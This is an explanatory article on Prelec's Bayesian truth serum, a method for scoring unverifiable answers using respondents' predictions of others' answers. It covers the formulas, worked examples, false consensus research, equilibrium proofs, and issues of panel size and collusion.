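# Bayesian truth serum: using questions about others' answers to get honest advice

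## Why is it hard to pay for honest advice that cannot be checked?

The Bayesian truth serum (BTS) is a method of scoring answers that the person asking cannot check. Drazen Prelec, a professor of management and economics at MIT, published it in *Science* in 2004. Each respondent gives an answer and predicts how the other respondents will answer. Answers that turn out to be more common than the group predicted get high scores. Under certain assumptions, a respondent who wants a high score does best by being honest. Prelec had surveys of opinions and habits in mind, but anyone who pays for advice faces the same difficulty. A client might also auction the right to advise, and the bidding could in principle include questions about other people's answers.

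Suppose a client asks a panel of advisors whether to adopt a plan. The advisors, who may be people or computer programs, have each studied the plan and formed an opinion. The client will never learn whether the plan was good. If the client rejects it, nobody will see what it would have done, and if the client adopts it, too many other things will affect the results for anyone to tell what the plan contributed. The client would still like to pay the advisors in a way that gives them a reason to say what they think.

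A flat fee doesn't do this, since it pays the same for a careful answer as for a careless or flattering one. Weaver and Prelec (2013), in *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, describe the same problem in opinion research. Survey firms may pay people for their time, but the amount does not depend on what they answer. It is hard to see how it could, because a firm runs a survey to get answers it doesn't already have. For example, only the person being asked knows the correct answer to "Have you ever exaggerated the deductions on your income tax return?"

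### Signals, priors and equilibrium

Economists call an advisor's actual view a *signal*, and an honest answer reveals it. In the example, the signal is either yes or no. What an advisor should expect from the rest of the panel depends on the advisor's own signal and on what the advisors believed before they studied the plan. The usual assumption is a *common prior*, meaning that all the advisors started from the same probabilities and differ now only because their signals differ.

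Suppose all the advisors know that plans of this kind come in two equally common types. Among advisors who study a plan, 90% favour it if it is the first type and 60% if it is the second. Before studying a plan, an advisor therefore gives each type a 50% chance and expects 75% of the panel to favour the plan.

Suppose an advisor reads the plan and dislikes it. Only 10% of advisors dislike a plan of the popular sort, while 40% dislike a plan of the second sort, so by Bayes' rule her probability that the plan is of the popular sort falls from 50% to 20%. This revised probability is her *posterior belief*. She now expects 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 60% = 66% of the panel to favour the plan. An advisor who likes the plan raises his probability that it is of the popular sort to 60%, and expects 78% of the panel to favour it. The two advisors make different predictions about the panel, although they started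 with the same beliefs and neither has made a mistake.

An advisor's best answer may depend on what the others do, so the theory uses the concept of equilibrium. A strategy is a rule that fixes what an advisor will report for each signal she might have. The advisors' strategies form a *Bayesian Nash equilibrium* if no advisor, given her signal, can raise her expected payment by changing her own strategy while the others keep theirs. In a truthful equilibrium, every advisor's strategy is honest. Such an equilibrium makes honesty the best choice only for an advisor who believes that the others are honest too. Prelec (2019), in *"Truth serum" mechanisms for survey research*, also assumes that respondents care only about their score, which is a strong assumption for an advisor with a stake in the plan.

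### Paying for a forecast

If the client could observe an outcome, there would be an old solution. Suppose the question is whether the plan will raise profits next year, and the client can later check the answer in the accounts. The client asks each advisor for a probability and pays by a scoring rule, which sets one payment if the event happens and another if it does not. *ExpEcon Methods*, Healy's lecture slides on eliciting beliefs, calls a scoring rule *proper* if a forecaster maximises her expected payment by announcing her true belief, and strictly proper if no other announcement does as well.

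The logarithmic rule is strictly proper. It pays the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to whatever then happened. Take an advisor who believes that the chance of higher profits is 70%, and compare three things she might report (natural logarithms):

| Report | Score if profits rise | Score if they don't | Expected score at a true belief of 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −0.693 | −0.693 | −0.693 |
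| 70% | −0.357 | −1.204 | −0.611 |
| 90% | −0.105 | −2.303 | −0.765 |

The scores are negative, but the client can add the same fixed fee to all of them without changing the differences between them. If the advisor believes the chance is 70% but reports 90%, she gains 0.25 when profits rise and loses 1.10 when they don't. Given her 70% belief, exaggerating lowers her expected score by about 0.15.

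Some reasonable-looking rules lack this property. Healy gives the example of a linear rule, which pays the announced probability q if the event happens and 1 − q if it does not. Our advisor, who believes the probability is 70%, would expect a payment of 0.58 if she reported it honestly and 0.70 if she claimed complete certainty, so she has an incentive to overstate her confidence. Even under proper rules, the argument for honesty depends on the forecaster caring only about the average payment. A cautious forecaster may move her report towards 50% to bring the two possible payments closer together. One remedy Healy discusses is to pay in chances of winning a fixed prize instead of money.

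These defects can be fixed, but somebody would still have to observe the outcome to find out which column of the table applies. Nobody can do that for the client's plan, or for much expert judgement. *Collective Revelation*, a paper on combining expert opinions, gives the example of a disease's prevalence, where estimates are valuable precisely because direct measurement is difficult.

### Paying for agreement

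A client who can't check advice against an outcome can still compare it with other advisors' answers. The obvious approach is to pay each advisor, say, $10 for agreeing with the majority. If most advisors are competent and honest, the majority answer is a fair guess at the right one, so the payment seems to reward being right.

An advisor who dislikes the plan is almost certain that "yes" will win on a large and honest panel, because at least 60% of advisors favour the plan, whichever kind it is. She therefore expects to earn $10 by lying and nothing by telling the truth. The incentive to lie is weaker, but remains, if the scheme instead pays her $10 for agreeing with one other advisor chosen at random. She expects that advisor to say yes with probability 66%, so lying is worth $6.60 on average and telling the truth $3.40. Weaver and Prelec object to "consensus scoring" for the same reason,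 that it rewards deception by anyone who suspects her opinion is in the minority.

If every advisor with doubts reasons this way, the client sees a unanimous yes whether 90% of advisors favour the plan or 40% privately dislike it. The panel's answers then carry no information. No advisor has a reason to answer differently, because one who expects everyone else to say yes does best by saying yes too, and she doesn't need to read the file to do that.

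### Asking about the others

The BTS adds what may be called a *meta-question*: what share of the panel will answer yes? Unlike the question about the plan, this one has an outcome that the client will observe, namely the count of the answers. The client can therefore pay for the prediction with a proper scoring rule. (An advisor's full belief about the share is a spread of possibilities, here 90% or 60% with different weights. Her probability that a randomly chosen colleague says yes is a single number, and the client needs only that.)

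The advisor who dislikes the plan could truthfully predict 66% and still lie by voting yes. But a client who knew the common prior could infer her signal from her prediction, because an advisor who liked the plan would have predicted 78%. Most clients don't know the prior, and the BTS doesn't need it. As Weaver and Prelec point out, the BTS does require that people actually treat their own opinions as evidence about the opinions of others. Psychologists had been collecting data for decades on whether people do this.

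### False consensus

In 1931 Katz and Allport noticed that students who admitted to more cheating in exams also thought that more of their fellow students cheated. The best-known demonstration of this pattern is *The "False Consensus Effect"* (Ross, Greene and House, 1977). The researchers asked 80 Stanford undergraduates to walk around campus for half an hour wearing a sandwich board that said "Eat at Joe's" or "Repent". The students could refuse without losing their course credit, and 48 agreed. Those who agreed estimated on average that 62.2% of students would agree, while those who refused estimated 33.0%. In a questionnaire on 34 traits, habits and expectations, the researchers found a difference in the same direction for 32 of them.

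Ross and colleagues claim that people who make a choice think it more common than other people do, not that they always believe themselves to be in the majority. A man who walks a tightrope between skyscrapers knows that few would follow him, but he finds the choice less odd than the rest of us do. Students who called themselves shy thought that 45.9% of college students were shy, while the others thought 35.9% were. This matters for the client's panel because the advisors with doubts know that they are probably outnumbered.

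Ross and colleagues called the effect "false" consensus because they regarded it as an egocentric bias. Two arguments for calling it an error seem strong at first. The true share is a single number, so if two groups estimate it differently, at least one must be wrong. And a person's own choice is only one case, which seems too little to base an estimate on.

Robyn Dawes, a psychologist at Carnegie Mellon University, criticized this reasoning in 1989 and restated his argument in *A message from psychologists to economists* (1999). Two people each draw one chip from a bag that holds blue and red chips in unknown proportions. If one draws blue and the other red, their estimates of the share of blue chips should now differ. If one chip should not change an estimate, then neither should the next, and a person who had drawn 100,000 chips would have learned nothing. A person's own answer is likewise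 one draw from the population, and she has no reason to ignore it just because it is hers. Advisors on the client's panel can also reach different estimates without any error of reasoning. The true share in favour is either 90% or 60%, so the estimates of 78% and 66% are both wrong, but each is the best that an advisor with that signal can do.

Dawes also worked out a small case in which three people answer yes or no to two statements. One person says yes to only the first, and the other two say yes to only the second. Each then estimates the share of yes answers to each statement. If all three ignore their own answers and estimate 1/2 for both statements, their mean squared error is 1/36, about 0.028. If each instead estimates 5/9 for the statement she said yes to and 4/9 for the other, the error falls to 2/81, about 0.025. The person in the minority does worse this way, with a squared error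 of 4/81 on each statement, but she could not have known beforehand that she was in the minority.

The advisor's answer is informative because whatever led her to it has probably led others to it as well. The argument does not depend on her own vote shifting the count, though Dawes reports that colleagues who accepted this example attributed it to the tiny group, in which each person's answer is a third of the total.

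People should draw some inference from their own answers, but they may draw too much, which Dawes himself grants would be a truly false consensus. Krueger and Clement (1994), in *The Truly False Consensus Effect*, found such overweighting. They asked 97 students at Brown University whether they agreed with the statement "Criticism or scolding hurts me terribly" and how many people would agree. Then they showed each student the answer of another person, supposedly picked at random, and let the student revise the estimate. A statistician would give the two answers equal weight. In the revised estimates, a student's own answer made a difference of about 21 percentage points and the other person's answer less than 10. In another of their experiments, which used 40 statements, the bias persisted even when students were warned about it or told the true figure after each estimate. Yet the same experiment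 also supports Dawes. The students' estimates tracked the true figures only weakly (an average correlation of 0.07), and the correlation fell to 0.01 once Krueger and Clement removed the influence of the students' own answers, so almost all of the little accuracy they had came from those answers.

Researchers still disagree about the size of the bias. Weaver and Prelec cite an experiment by Engelmann and Strobel (2000), who told participants what a random subset of their peers had chosen. Those participants gave their own choices no more weight than their peers' choices, and often too little.

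The client doesn't need to settle much of this dispute. The scoring idea requires people who hold an opinion to give higher estimates of its frequency than people who don't, and both camps agree that they do. An advisor who relies too heavily on her own view widens the gap between the predictions without reversing it. The theorem behind the BTS makes the stronger assumption that advisors with the same signal make identical predictions, and Weaver and Prelec concede that the predictions of like-minded people vary considerably in practice. These findings also may not carry over to advisors, because the experiments above concern students' traits and small decisions that the participants hadn't discussed together. Advisors who have already discussed the plan and know how the vote will go learn nothing more about the panel from their own opinions, so their predictions will all be the same.

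When the advisors have kept their views to themselves, one who dislikes the plan expects 34% of the panel to answer no. She knows that the advisors who like the plan will predict only 22%. So she expects "no" to lose the vote but still be more common than the panel as a whole predicted. The Bayesian truth serum pays for answers that are more common than predicted.

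## How does the Bayesian truth serum score an answer?

The client asks each advisor separately to answer the question and to predict what percentage of the panel will give each possible answer. A yes-or-no question needs only one percentage, because predicting 60% yes implies 40% no.

From the replies, the client works out two figures for each possible answer k. The actual share x̄ₖ is the fraction of the panel that gave the answer. The mean predicted share ȳₖ is the geometric mean of the advisors' predictions, which the client finds by averaging the logarithms of the predicted shares and converting the average back into a share. An advisor who gave answer k then earns

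information score = ln(x̄ₖ / ȳₖ)

The information score is positive if the answer was more common than predicted and negative if it was less common. In *A Truth Serum for Sharing Rewards*, Carvalho and Larson (2011) give the example of an answer that half the respondents choose. If the predictions averaged 25%, the information score is ln 2, or +0.69. If they averaged 75%, it is ln(2/3), or −0.41. Prelec describes the rule as handicapping the answers against the predictions.

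The other part of the score depends on the advisor's own prediction, yₖ for each answer k:

prediction score = Σₖ x̄ₖ ln(yₖ / x̄ₖ)

This is the logarithmic scoring rule again, applied to each colleague's answer and averaged over the panel. Dividing by x̄ₖ only shifts the scores so that a perfect prediction gets zero and any other gets less than zero.

The full BTS score is the information score plus α times the prediction score, where α is a positive number the client chooses. Kong and Schoenebeck's *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling* (2016) multiplies the information score by α instead, so a large α in that paper gives the predictions less weight. On a large panel, no single advisor can noticeably move the actual shares or the mean predictions, so her answer affects only her information score and her prediction affects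 only her prediction score. She can therefore consider the two questions separately, and α determines how much the second counts relative to the first.

### A worked example

Suppose the plan is equally likely to be good or bad. If it is good, 80% of advisors who study it find favourable evidence, and if it is bad, 50% do. All the advisors know these figures. An honest advisor says yes if her evidence is favourable and no if it isn't.

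An advisor with favourable evidence raises her probability that the plan is good from 1/2 to 8/13, or about 62%. She predicts that 8/13 × 80% + 5/13 × 50% = 68.5% of the panel will say yes. An advisor with unfavourable evidence lowers the probability to 2/7, about 29%, and predicts 58.6% yes. *Game of Duels*, by Cvitanic, Prelec and colleagues, gives a formula that leads to the same predictions. It divides the probability that two advisors both have favourable evidence, here 0.445, by the probability that a given advisor does, here 0.65.

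Now let the panel be large and honest. The client would see one of two patterns:

| State of the plan | Answer | Actual share | Mean predicted share | Information score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Yes | 80% | 66.4% | +0.187 |
| Good | No | 20% | 33.3% | −0.510 |
| Bad | Yes | 50% | 63.3% | −0.236 |
| Bad | No | 50% | 36.1% | +0.324 |

For example, when the plan is good, the geometric mean of the predicted shares of "yes" is e^(0.8 × ln 0.685 + 0.2 × ln 0.586) = e^(−0.410) = 0.664. The mean predicted shares for "yes" and "no" add up to slightly less than 100%, because a geometric mean is lower than an ordinary average whenever the predictions differ.

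An advisor doesn't know which pattern will appear, so she weights the scores by her own probabilities. With unfavourable evidence, she expects 2/7 × (−0.510) + 5/7 × 0.324 = +0.086 if she says no. If she says yes, she expects 2/7 × 0.187 + 5/7 × (−0.236) = −0.115. The same calculation with weights of 8/13 and 5/13 gives the expected scores of an advisor with favourable evidence:

| Advisor's evidence | Expected score for "yes" | Expected score for "no" | Truth margin |
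|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable | +0.024 | −0.189 | 0.21 |
| Unfavourable | −0.115 | +0.086 | 0.20 |

The *truth margin* is the expected score of an honest answer minus the expected score of the best dishonest one. Both margins are positive, so each advisor does best by being honest if the others are. If the client paid $100 per point, a lie about the plan would cost an advisor about $20 on average.

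The advisor with unfavourable evidence expects only 41.4% of the panel to answer "no", as she does. She still gains because advisors with favourable evidence predict only 31.5% for "no", which pulls the mean prediction below her own.

### Misstating a prediction

Keep the same advisor, whose honest prediction is 58.6% yes, and let her report something else. The panel is large, so her information score doesn't change. Her expected prediction score, at α = 1, does:

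| Predicted share of "yes" | Expected prediction score | Expected loss from misstating |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | −0.055 | 0.015 |
| 58.6% (honest) | −0.040 | 0 |
| 68.5% | −0.062 | 0.022 |
| 90% | −0.378 | 0.337 |

Even her honest prediction has a negative expected score. The actual share will be 80% or 50%, and she can't know which, so her prediction will be off by some amount.

The penalty is small for a modest misstatement and grows quickly for an extreme one. If she copies the prediction of an advisor with favourable evidence, she loses 0.022, about a tenth of what she would lose by giving the wrong answer about the plan. A careless advisor could therefore be ten percentage points off and lose little. The client can raise α to increase the penalty for such errors, but then the scores no longer sum to zero.

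If she poses as an advisor with favourable evidence in both replies, she loses on both. Her expected total falls from +0.046 to −0.177.

Without the prediction score, advisors on a large panel would have no reason to think about the meta-question. The client would still use their predictions to decide which answers were surprisingly common, so careless predictions would make the information scores meaningless.

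### Why the scores sum to zero

At α = 1, the advisors' scores add up to zero whatever they report. Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026) point this out in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, which uses the BTS to train language models.

We can see why by averaging each part over the panel. A fraction x̄ₖ of the advisors gave answer k, and each earned ln(x̄ₖ / ȳₖ), so the average information score is Σₖ x̄ₖ ln(x̄ₖ / ȳₖ). The client scores every prediction against the same actual shares, so averaging the prediction scores only replaces ln yₖ with its average over the advisors. That average is ln ȳₖ, because ȳₖ is the geometric mean of the predictions. The average prediction score is therefore Σₖ x̄ₖ ln(ȳₖ / x̄ₖ), the negative of the average information score. In the example with a good plan, the two averages are +0.048 and −0.048. They would not cancel if the client used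 an ordinary average of the predictions instead of the geometric mean.

Cvitanic and colleagues derive the same scores from payments between pairs of advisors, which they call duels. On a panel of n advisors, each advisor pays each colleague

(1/n) × ln(actual share of the colleague's answer / the payer's prediction of that share)

An advisor thus gives points to a colleague whose answer was more common than she predicted. If the answer was less common than she predicted, the logarithm is negative and she takes points from the colleague. Across all these duels, the net points her colleagues give her for her answer add up to her information score, and the net points she gives them for theirs add up to her prediction score with the sign reversed. Since points only move between advisors, all the advisors' scores sum to zero.

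Suppose 100 advisors judge a good plan, and 80 say yes and 20 say no. An advisor who said no had predicted 58.6% yes. The actual share was 80%, so she pays each colleague who said yes 0.312/100. That colleague had predicted 31.5% no, which overestimated the actual share of 20%, so she pays him another 0.455/100, for a total of 0.767/100. Advisors who gave the same answer made the same prediction, so their payments to each other cancel. Each of the 80 collects from 20 people and ends with +0.153, while each of the 20 pays 80 people and ends with −0.614. If the plan is bad and the panel splits evenly, each advisor who said yes ends with −0.310 and each who said no with +0.310.

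Prelec shows that on a large, honest panel an advisor's total score equals the logarithm of the probability she gave to the true state, plus a constant that is the same for everyone. The advisors who said yes had given the good state a probability of 8/13, and the others had given it 2/7. The logarithm of the ratio of these probabilities is 0.767, the figure from the duels. An honest advisor with misleading evidence can therefore lose heavily, and honesty is her best policy only on average.

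Cvitanic and colleagues derive the logarithm from seven conditions on the duels. The first six reduce each payment to a function of two numbers, the actual share of the recipient's answer and the payer's prediction of it. The seventh, borrowed from information theory, requires payments to add when the shares multiply and the predictions multiply. Up to a constant multiple, the only continuous function that does this and is zero for a correct prediction is the logarithm of the ratio of the share to the prediction.

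Because the scores sum to zero, a client with a fixed budget can promise each advisor a flat fee plus the score, and her total bill will be the same whatever the panel replies. With any other weight, the total depends on the replies. If the plan is good and 100 honest advisors reply, the scores add a net 2.4 points to her bill at α = 0.5 and subtract 4.8 points at α = 2.

She probably does need the flat fee. An honest advisor with favourable evidence expects a total of −0.025, since her expected prediction score of −0.049 outweighs the +0.024 for her answer. Honesty is still much better for her than saying no, which would lower her total to −0.238. But if the score were her only pay and she could withdraw after studying the plan, she would do better to withdraw.

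### Panels of limited size

The client can apply the formulas to a panel of ten, but each advisor's replies then affect the averages used to score her. If the client paid only the information score, an advisor who said no could reduce her prediction for "no" from 41.4% to 1%. This would lower the mean prediction for her answer and add 0.37 to her score, which is more than the truth margin on the large panel.

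Mytsyk and colleagues prove that, at α = 1, the prediction score exactly removes this temptation. The advisor is one of ten panel members, so her own vote adds (1/10) ln y to her prediction score, where y is the share she predicted for her own answer. Her prediction also enters the geometric mean, which subtracts (1/10) ln y from her information score. The two terms cancel, leaving a logarithmic score for predicting the other nine answers. This result covers only her prediction. Her vote still raises the actual share of whichever answer she gives, which can matter on a small panel.

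Prelec also published a separate formula for finite groups of at least three. Mytsyk and colleagues describe it as a set of pairwise comparisons, each of which leaves out the two respondents involved when it counts the answers. It also uses Laplace smoothing, which adds one imaginary vote for every possible answer so that no share is ever zero. If c of the other n − 2 advisors gave answer k, and there are m possible answers, the smoothed share is

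(c + 1) / (n − 2 + m)

If six of ten advisors say yes, comparing two of those six leaves four yes votes among the other eight. The smoothed share of "yes" is then 5/10, whereas the simpler formula would use 6/10. In a duel, the advisor who receives points would get ln(smoothed share / the other advisor's prediction). The scores in this version also sum to zero at α = 1.

Smoothing the shares doesn't help with an advisor who predicts 0%. If he predicts that nobody will say no and somebody does, his prediction score is minus infinity. The geometric mean of the predictions for "no" also falls to zero, so everyone who said no gets an infinite information score. Carvalho and Larson avoid this by replacing every actual and predicted share p with (1 − ε)p + ε/m, where m is the number of possible answers and ε is small. With two answers and ε = 0.01, a prediction of 0% counts as 0.5%.

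Mytsyk and colleagues give a numerical example in which six agents rate each other's work as 1 or 2 and predict the ratings. All five who rate agent B choose 2. Three of them predicted that everyone would, one predicted that 80% would, and one predicted 20%. The ordinary average of these predictions is 80%, but the geometric mean after the correction is 69%, so each of the five earns an information score of +0.36. The agent who predicted 20% also gets a prediction score of −1.56 and ends with −1.19, although she gave the same rating as everyone else. Mytsyk and colleagues note that disagreement among the predictions generally lowers the geometric mean and raises information scores.

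With the correction, the five scores for agent B's ratings sum to about +0.05 instead of zero, because the adjusted shares no longer match the actual votes. Carvalho and Larson simulated groups of 5 to 150 agents with ten possible ratings and found that this excess was largest when there were no more agents than ratings, and negligible with 100 or more agents. They suggest keeping the number of possible answers below about the square root of the group size, which would allow a panel of 30 roughly five options.

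They also show that with two answers and ε = 0.01, a score must lie between −10.6 and +5.3. At $100 a point, a client who wanted to be certain that no advisor would ever owe her money would have to add a flat fee of about $1,060, even when the truth margin is $20. In practice a much smaller fee would usually be enough, since an honest advisor on the large panel above never loses more than $61.

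## What does the truth serum guarantee, and what does it leave open?

In the example, an advisor with unfavourable evidence expected to score 0.20 more by saying no than by saying yes. The size of this truth margin depends on the percentages chosen, but Prelec proved in 2004 that, under certain assumptions, it is positive for any common prior.

His theorem has two parts. First, honest answers and honest predictions together form a strict Bayesian Nash equilibrium, so an advisor who expects everyone else to be honest lowers her expected score if she changes either reply. Second, no other equilibrium gives the panel a higher average information score. Both parts hold for every positive α, and the client doesn't need to know the prior, only which answers to offer.

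### The assumptions

The advisors must share a prior. Suppose one advisor thinks 90% of such plans are good, while all the others think 50% are. She finds unfavourable evidence, but it only lowers her probability that the plan is good to 78%. Using the scores from the earlier table, she expects −0.33 for answering "no" and +0.09 for answering "yes", so she lies. With these figures, an advisor who finds unfavourable evidence has a reason to lie whenever her prior is above about 67%.

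Advisors with different signals must also hold different beliefs about the panel. If they all know that exactly 70% of advisors favour plans of this kind, everyone predicts 70%, the actual share is 70%, and both answers score zero, so lying doesn't lower an advisor's score. The same happens if the client offers both "yes" and "definitely yes" and advisors choose between them by temperament rather than evidence. Prelec notes that the client must also offer one answer for each signal. An advisor who would support the plan only at half the price can't answer a yes-or-no question honestly.

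The signals must be independent draws from the same distribution, given the state. Suppose the client recruits five supporters and five opponents of the plan and tells them so. An opponent knows that four of her nine colleagues oppose the plan, while a supporter knows that five of his do. Opponents therefore predict a smaller share of "no" answers than supporters do, which reverses the usual pattern. If the client compares the advisors in pairs and counts the answers of the other eight, an opponent scores −0.13 on average for an honest "no" and +0.12 for a false "yes". An advisor whose taste runs against the panel's can also expect a higher score from lying. If she likes 50% of good plans and 80% of bad ones, liking a plan makes her think that it is probably bad, and "no" has the higher expected score.

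Shared sources do less harm than one might expect. For example, many advisors may have relied on the same market survey, which may be flawed. *Incentive Compatible Surveys via Posterior Probabilities* (Cvitanić, Prelec and colleagues, 2019) handles such cases with a theorem of de Finetti. If the members of an infinitely large panel are interchangeable, there is always some description of the state that makes their signals independent. Here the description would include whether the survey is flawed. The "state" in Prelec's theorem is therefore the true distribution of opinion among advisors, from which the client may learn little about whether the plan is good.

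Strictly, the panel must be infinite, so that no single advisor can move the averages. On a panel of three, the simple formula can reward a dishonest answer. At α = 1, an advisor with favourable evidence expects to score −0.10 if she says yes and +0.16 if she says no, because one vote in three is enough to make the rarer answer look surprisingly common. For any particular prior, a large enough panel should restore the incentive to be honest, since the influence of one vote shrinks as the panel grows and the truth margin doesn't. But Cvitanić and colleagues note that no finite panel makes the BTS incentive compatible in general.

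Finally, the advisors must care only about their expected score. At $100 per point, lying costs an advisor about $20 in the example, so a supplier who wants the plan adopted could pay her $25 to lie. The theorem also assumes that the advisors already have their signals. If an advisor would have to read a long file to form an opinion, she could skip it, say yes and predict 65%. At α = 1, this lowers her score by about 0.075 points on average, or $7.50. If the time she saves is worth more than that to her, the client must pay more per point or get an answer from someone who hasn't read the file.

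### Why honesty pays

Kong and Schoenebeck reproduce Prelec's short proof of the first part. If everyone else is honest, the advisor should predict honestly, because the prediction score is a logarithmic scoring rule. The harder step is showing that she should also answer honestly.

Call her answer k. On a large honest panel, the actual share of k is P(k | state), the probability that an advisor has signal k in the true state. A colleague with signal s predicts a share of P(k | s). Since the logarithm of a geometric mean is the average of the logarithms,

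information score = average over colleagues of ln [P(k | state) / P(k | s)]

Once the state is fixed, one advisor's signal carries no further information about another's, so P(k | state) equals P(k | state, s). Bayes' rule then allows us to exchange the state and the answer:

P(k | state, s) / P(k | s) = P(state | s, k) / P(state | s)

Substituting this into the first formula gives

information score = average over colleagues of ln [P(state | s, k) / P(state | s)]

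The denominator is the probability a colleague now gives to the true state. The numerator is the probability he would give it if he learned and believed the advisor's answer. An answer therefore earns points for moving colleagues' beliefs towards the true state.

Suppose an advisor says no to a bad plan. A colleague with favourable evidence thinks there is a 38.5% chance that the plan is bad, and would raise his estimate to 61.0% if he learned that she had unfavourable evidence. The logarithm of the ratio of the second estimate to the first is 0.461. A colleague with unfavourable evidence would raise his estimate from 71.4% to 86.2%, which gives a logarithm of 0.188. When the plan is bad, half the panel has each kind of evidence, so the average is 0.324, the same score as in the earlier table.

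The advisor can't affect the denominator. The numerator is the logarithmic score of a forecast, and her answer determines which forecast the client scores. If she knew her colleague's signal s, her own belief about the state would be P(state | s, her signal). The logarithmic rule is strictly proper, so she does best when the scored forecast matches this belief, which happens when she reports her true signal. She doesn't know her colleague's signal, but the same answer is best whatever that signal is.

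### A proof from information theory

For the second part of the theorem, Kong and Schoenebeck replace Prelec's algebra with an argument about *mutual information*. The mutual information of two variables measures how much learning one improves, on average, the logarithmic score of the best forecast of the other. It is zero if the variables are independent.

On an honest panel, an advisor's expected information score is exactly

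I(state; her signal | a colleague's signal)

which is the information that her signal gives about the state to someone who already knows one colleague's signal. In the example it comes to 0.046 (an average of +0.024 for advisors with favourable evidence and +0.086 for the others, weighted by how common they are).

In any other equilibrium, the advisors may misreport their signals, but the prediction score still gives them a reason to forecast the others' reports correctly. The average information score is therefore the mutual information between one advisor's report and the overall distribution of reports, again for someone who knows a colleague's signal. On a large panel, the true state determines that distribution, so the distribution can't contain more information than the state does. Each report is a processed version of a signal, and by the *data processing inequality*, processing a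 signal without further evidence can't add information to it. The average information score therefore can't exceed 0.046.

If every advisor with unfavourable evidence tossed a coin to decide her answer, and the panel's predictions took this into account, the average would fall to 0.018. If everyone tossed coins, it would be zero.

Kong and Schoenebeck show that the information score could replace the logarithm with any convex function of the ratio of predicted to actual shares, and honesty would still give a higher average score than any other equilibrium. But honesty might then no longer be an equilibrium, because an individual advisor could gain by lying.

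### Why the payment is logarithmic

An earlier paper on duels derived the logarithm from conditions on payments between pairs of advisors. Cvitanić and colleagues start from what an honest panel should earn. They assume that the client doesn't know the prior and wants a scheme that makes honesty a strict equilibrium under all priors. They also require that an advisor's pay depend only on how common the signals are and on the probabilities that she and the others gave to the true state.

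The difference between any two advisors' pay must then be proportional to the difference between the logarithms of the probabilities they gave to the true state, provided two further conditions hold. First, the payments must be smooth. Second, a third advisor's beliefs must not affect how the gap between two advisors' payments responds to small joint changes in those two advisors' probabilities. The second condition is needed, because the paper gives a formula with added fourth-power terms that violates it and still rewards honesty. The theorem also needs at least three possible states. With only two, as in our example, quadratic rules can work too.

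Even without the second condition, a scheme of this kind must rank the advisors by the probability they gave to the true state. Suppose an advisor with favourable evidence earned less than one without it when the plan was good. She would have to earn more than him when the plan was bad, or she would imitate him. But he thinks the plan is more likely to be bad than she does, so he would then want to imitate her.

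"State" here means the distribution of opinion, so this ranking isn't a ranking of expertise. Cvitanić and colleagues mention a survey that asks economists whether this year's inflation will be above a certain level. The economists who best estimate how many of their colleagues will predict high inflation aren't necessarily the best at predicting inflation.

An honest answer can also be wrong. In the example, half of an honest panel says yes to a bad plan. The theorem guarantees that these advisors report what their evidence suggests, but their evidence is misleading. If every advisor relied on the same flawed survey, the whole panel could be honest and mistaken.

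### Other equilibria

Under the BTS, honesty is an advisor's best strategy when the others are honest, but it isn't a *dominant* strategy, which would be best whatever the others did. Suppose all of an advisor's colleagues swap their answers, saying yes when their evidence is unfavourable and no when it is favourable, and predict the panel's answers accordingly. If her own evidence is unfavourable, she now expects a score of +0.086 for "yes" and −0.115 for "no", so she should swap too.

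If all the advisors swap "yes" and "no", they are in an equilibrium that pays exactly as much as honesty, and the client cannot remove it. If advisors find favourable evidence for 80% of good plans and 50% of bad ones, swapping produces the same replies as honesty would in a second world where those figures are 20% and 50%. A client who doesn't know the prior can't tell the two cases apart, so she must pay the same in both. The same is true with the worlds reversed. If honesty paid more than swapping in both worlds, honesty in the first would therefore have to pay both more and less than honesty in the second, which is impossible. Kong and Schoenebeck prove this for every mechanism that works without the prior. They aren't very worried by it, because swapping is unnatural, risky and as much work as honesty. The advisors would have to agree on it beforehand, while the ordinary meanings of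 "yes" and "no" make honesty the obvious choice.

Equilibria in which the answers carry no information are more worrying. If everyone answers by tossing a coin and predicts 50%, the actual shares match the predictions and every score is zero. An advisor who switches to her honest opinion still scores zero, so she has no reason to switch. The scores are also zero if everyone says yes and predicts 100% yes.

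In these equilibria the advisors are merely indifferent between answers. Cvitanić and colleagues show that when the scores sum to zero, every *strict* equilibrium of the BTS is either honest or a relabelling of honesty. Suppose advisors with two different signals gave the same answer. There are as many answers as signals, so at least one answer would go unused. Since the scores sum to zero, some advisor scores zero or less. If she switched to the unused answer, which nobody predicted either, she would score zero, by the convention that an answer with no votes and no predicted votes scores zero. She would lose nothing by switching, so the equilibrium wasn't strict.

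How much more an honest panel earns than an uninformative one depends on α. Since the average prediction score is the negative of the average information score, the panel's average total is (1 − α) times its average information score. At $100 per point, each advisor can expect:

| Equilibrium | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is honest | +$2.30 | $0 | −$4.60 |
| Everyone tosses a coin | $0 | $0 | $0 |

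When α is below 1, no equilibrium pays the panel more in total than honesty. At α = 1, every equilibrium pays the panel the same total. Above 1, the panel would earn more in total by tossing coins, so a client who raises α that far to get more careful predictions also gives the panel a reason to stop answering honestly.

Even with α at 0.5, honesty has only a small advantage. If reading the file costs each advisor $100 of her time, the client would have to pay about $4,400 per point before the panel did better by reading it than by agreeing not to.

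### Collusion

Uninformative equilibria are a problem for all *peer prediction* methods, which pay a respondent by comparing her report with other people's. In the original version (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2005), the client knows the prior and asks only for answers. For each answer, she works out what an advisor who holds it should predict about a colleague, then scores that prediction against what the colleague says.

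In our example with the logarithmic rule, honest advisors score −0.643 on average. If they all say yes regardless of their evidence, each scores −0.379, and anyone who switches to "no" drops to −0.535. Everyone saying yes is therefore a strict equilibrium, with a higher average score than honesty. This happens because the client's predictions are calculated for honest advisors and don't change when the advisors stop being honest. The BTS avoids this by using the panel's own predictions. If everyone knows that everyone will say yes, "yes" is no longer surprising and scores zero.

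In *Collusion-resistant, Incentive-compatible Feedback Payments*, Jurca and Faltings studied payments to buyers for feedback in online reputation systems. A buyer gains nothing from honest feedback unless someone pays for it, and buyers who have agreed on what to report can collect the payments without being honest. According to Kong and Schoenebeck, Jurca and Faltings used algorithms to design payments under which honesty earns strictly more than any other fixed rule for turning signals into reports. Their analysis does not settle what happens when buyers randomise, and the designer must know the prior. In later work they rewarded near-agreement instead of complete agreement, so identical reports would no longer earn the most.

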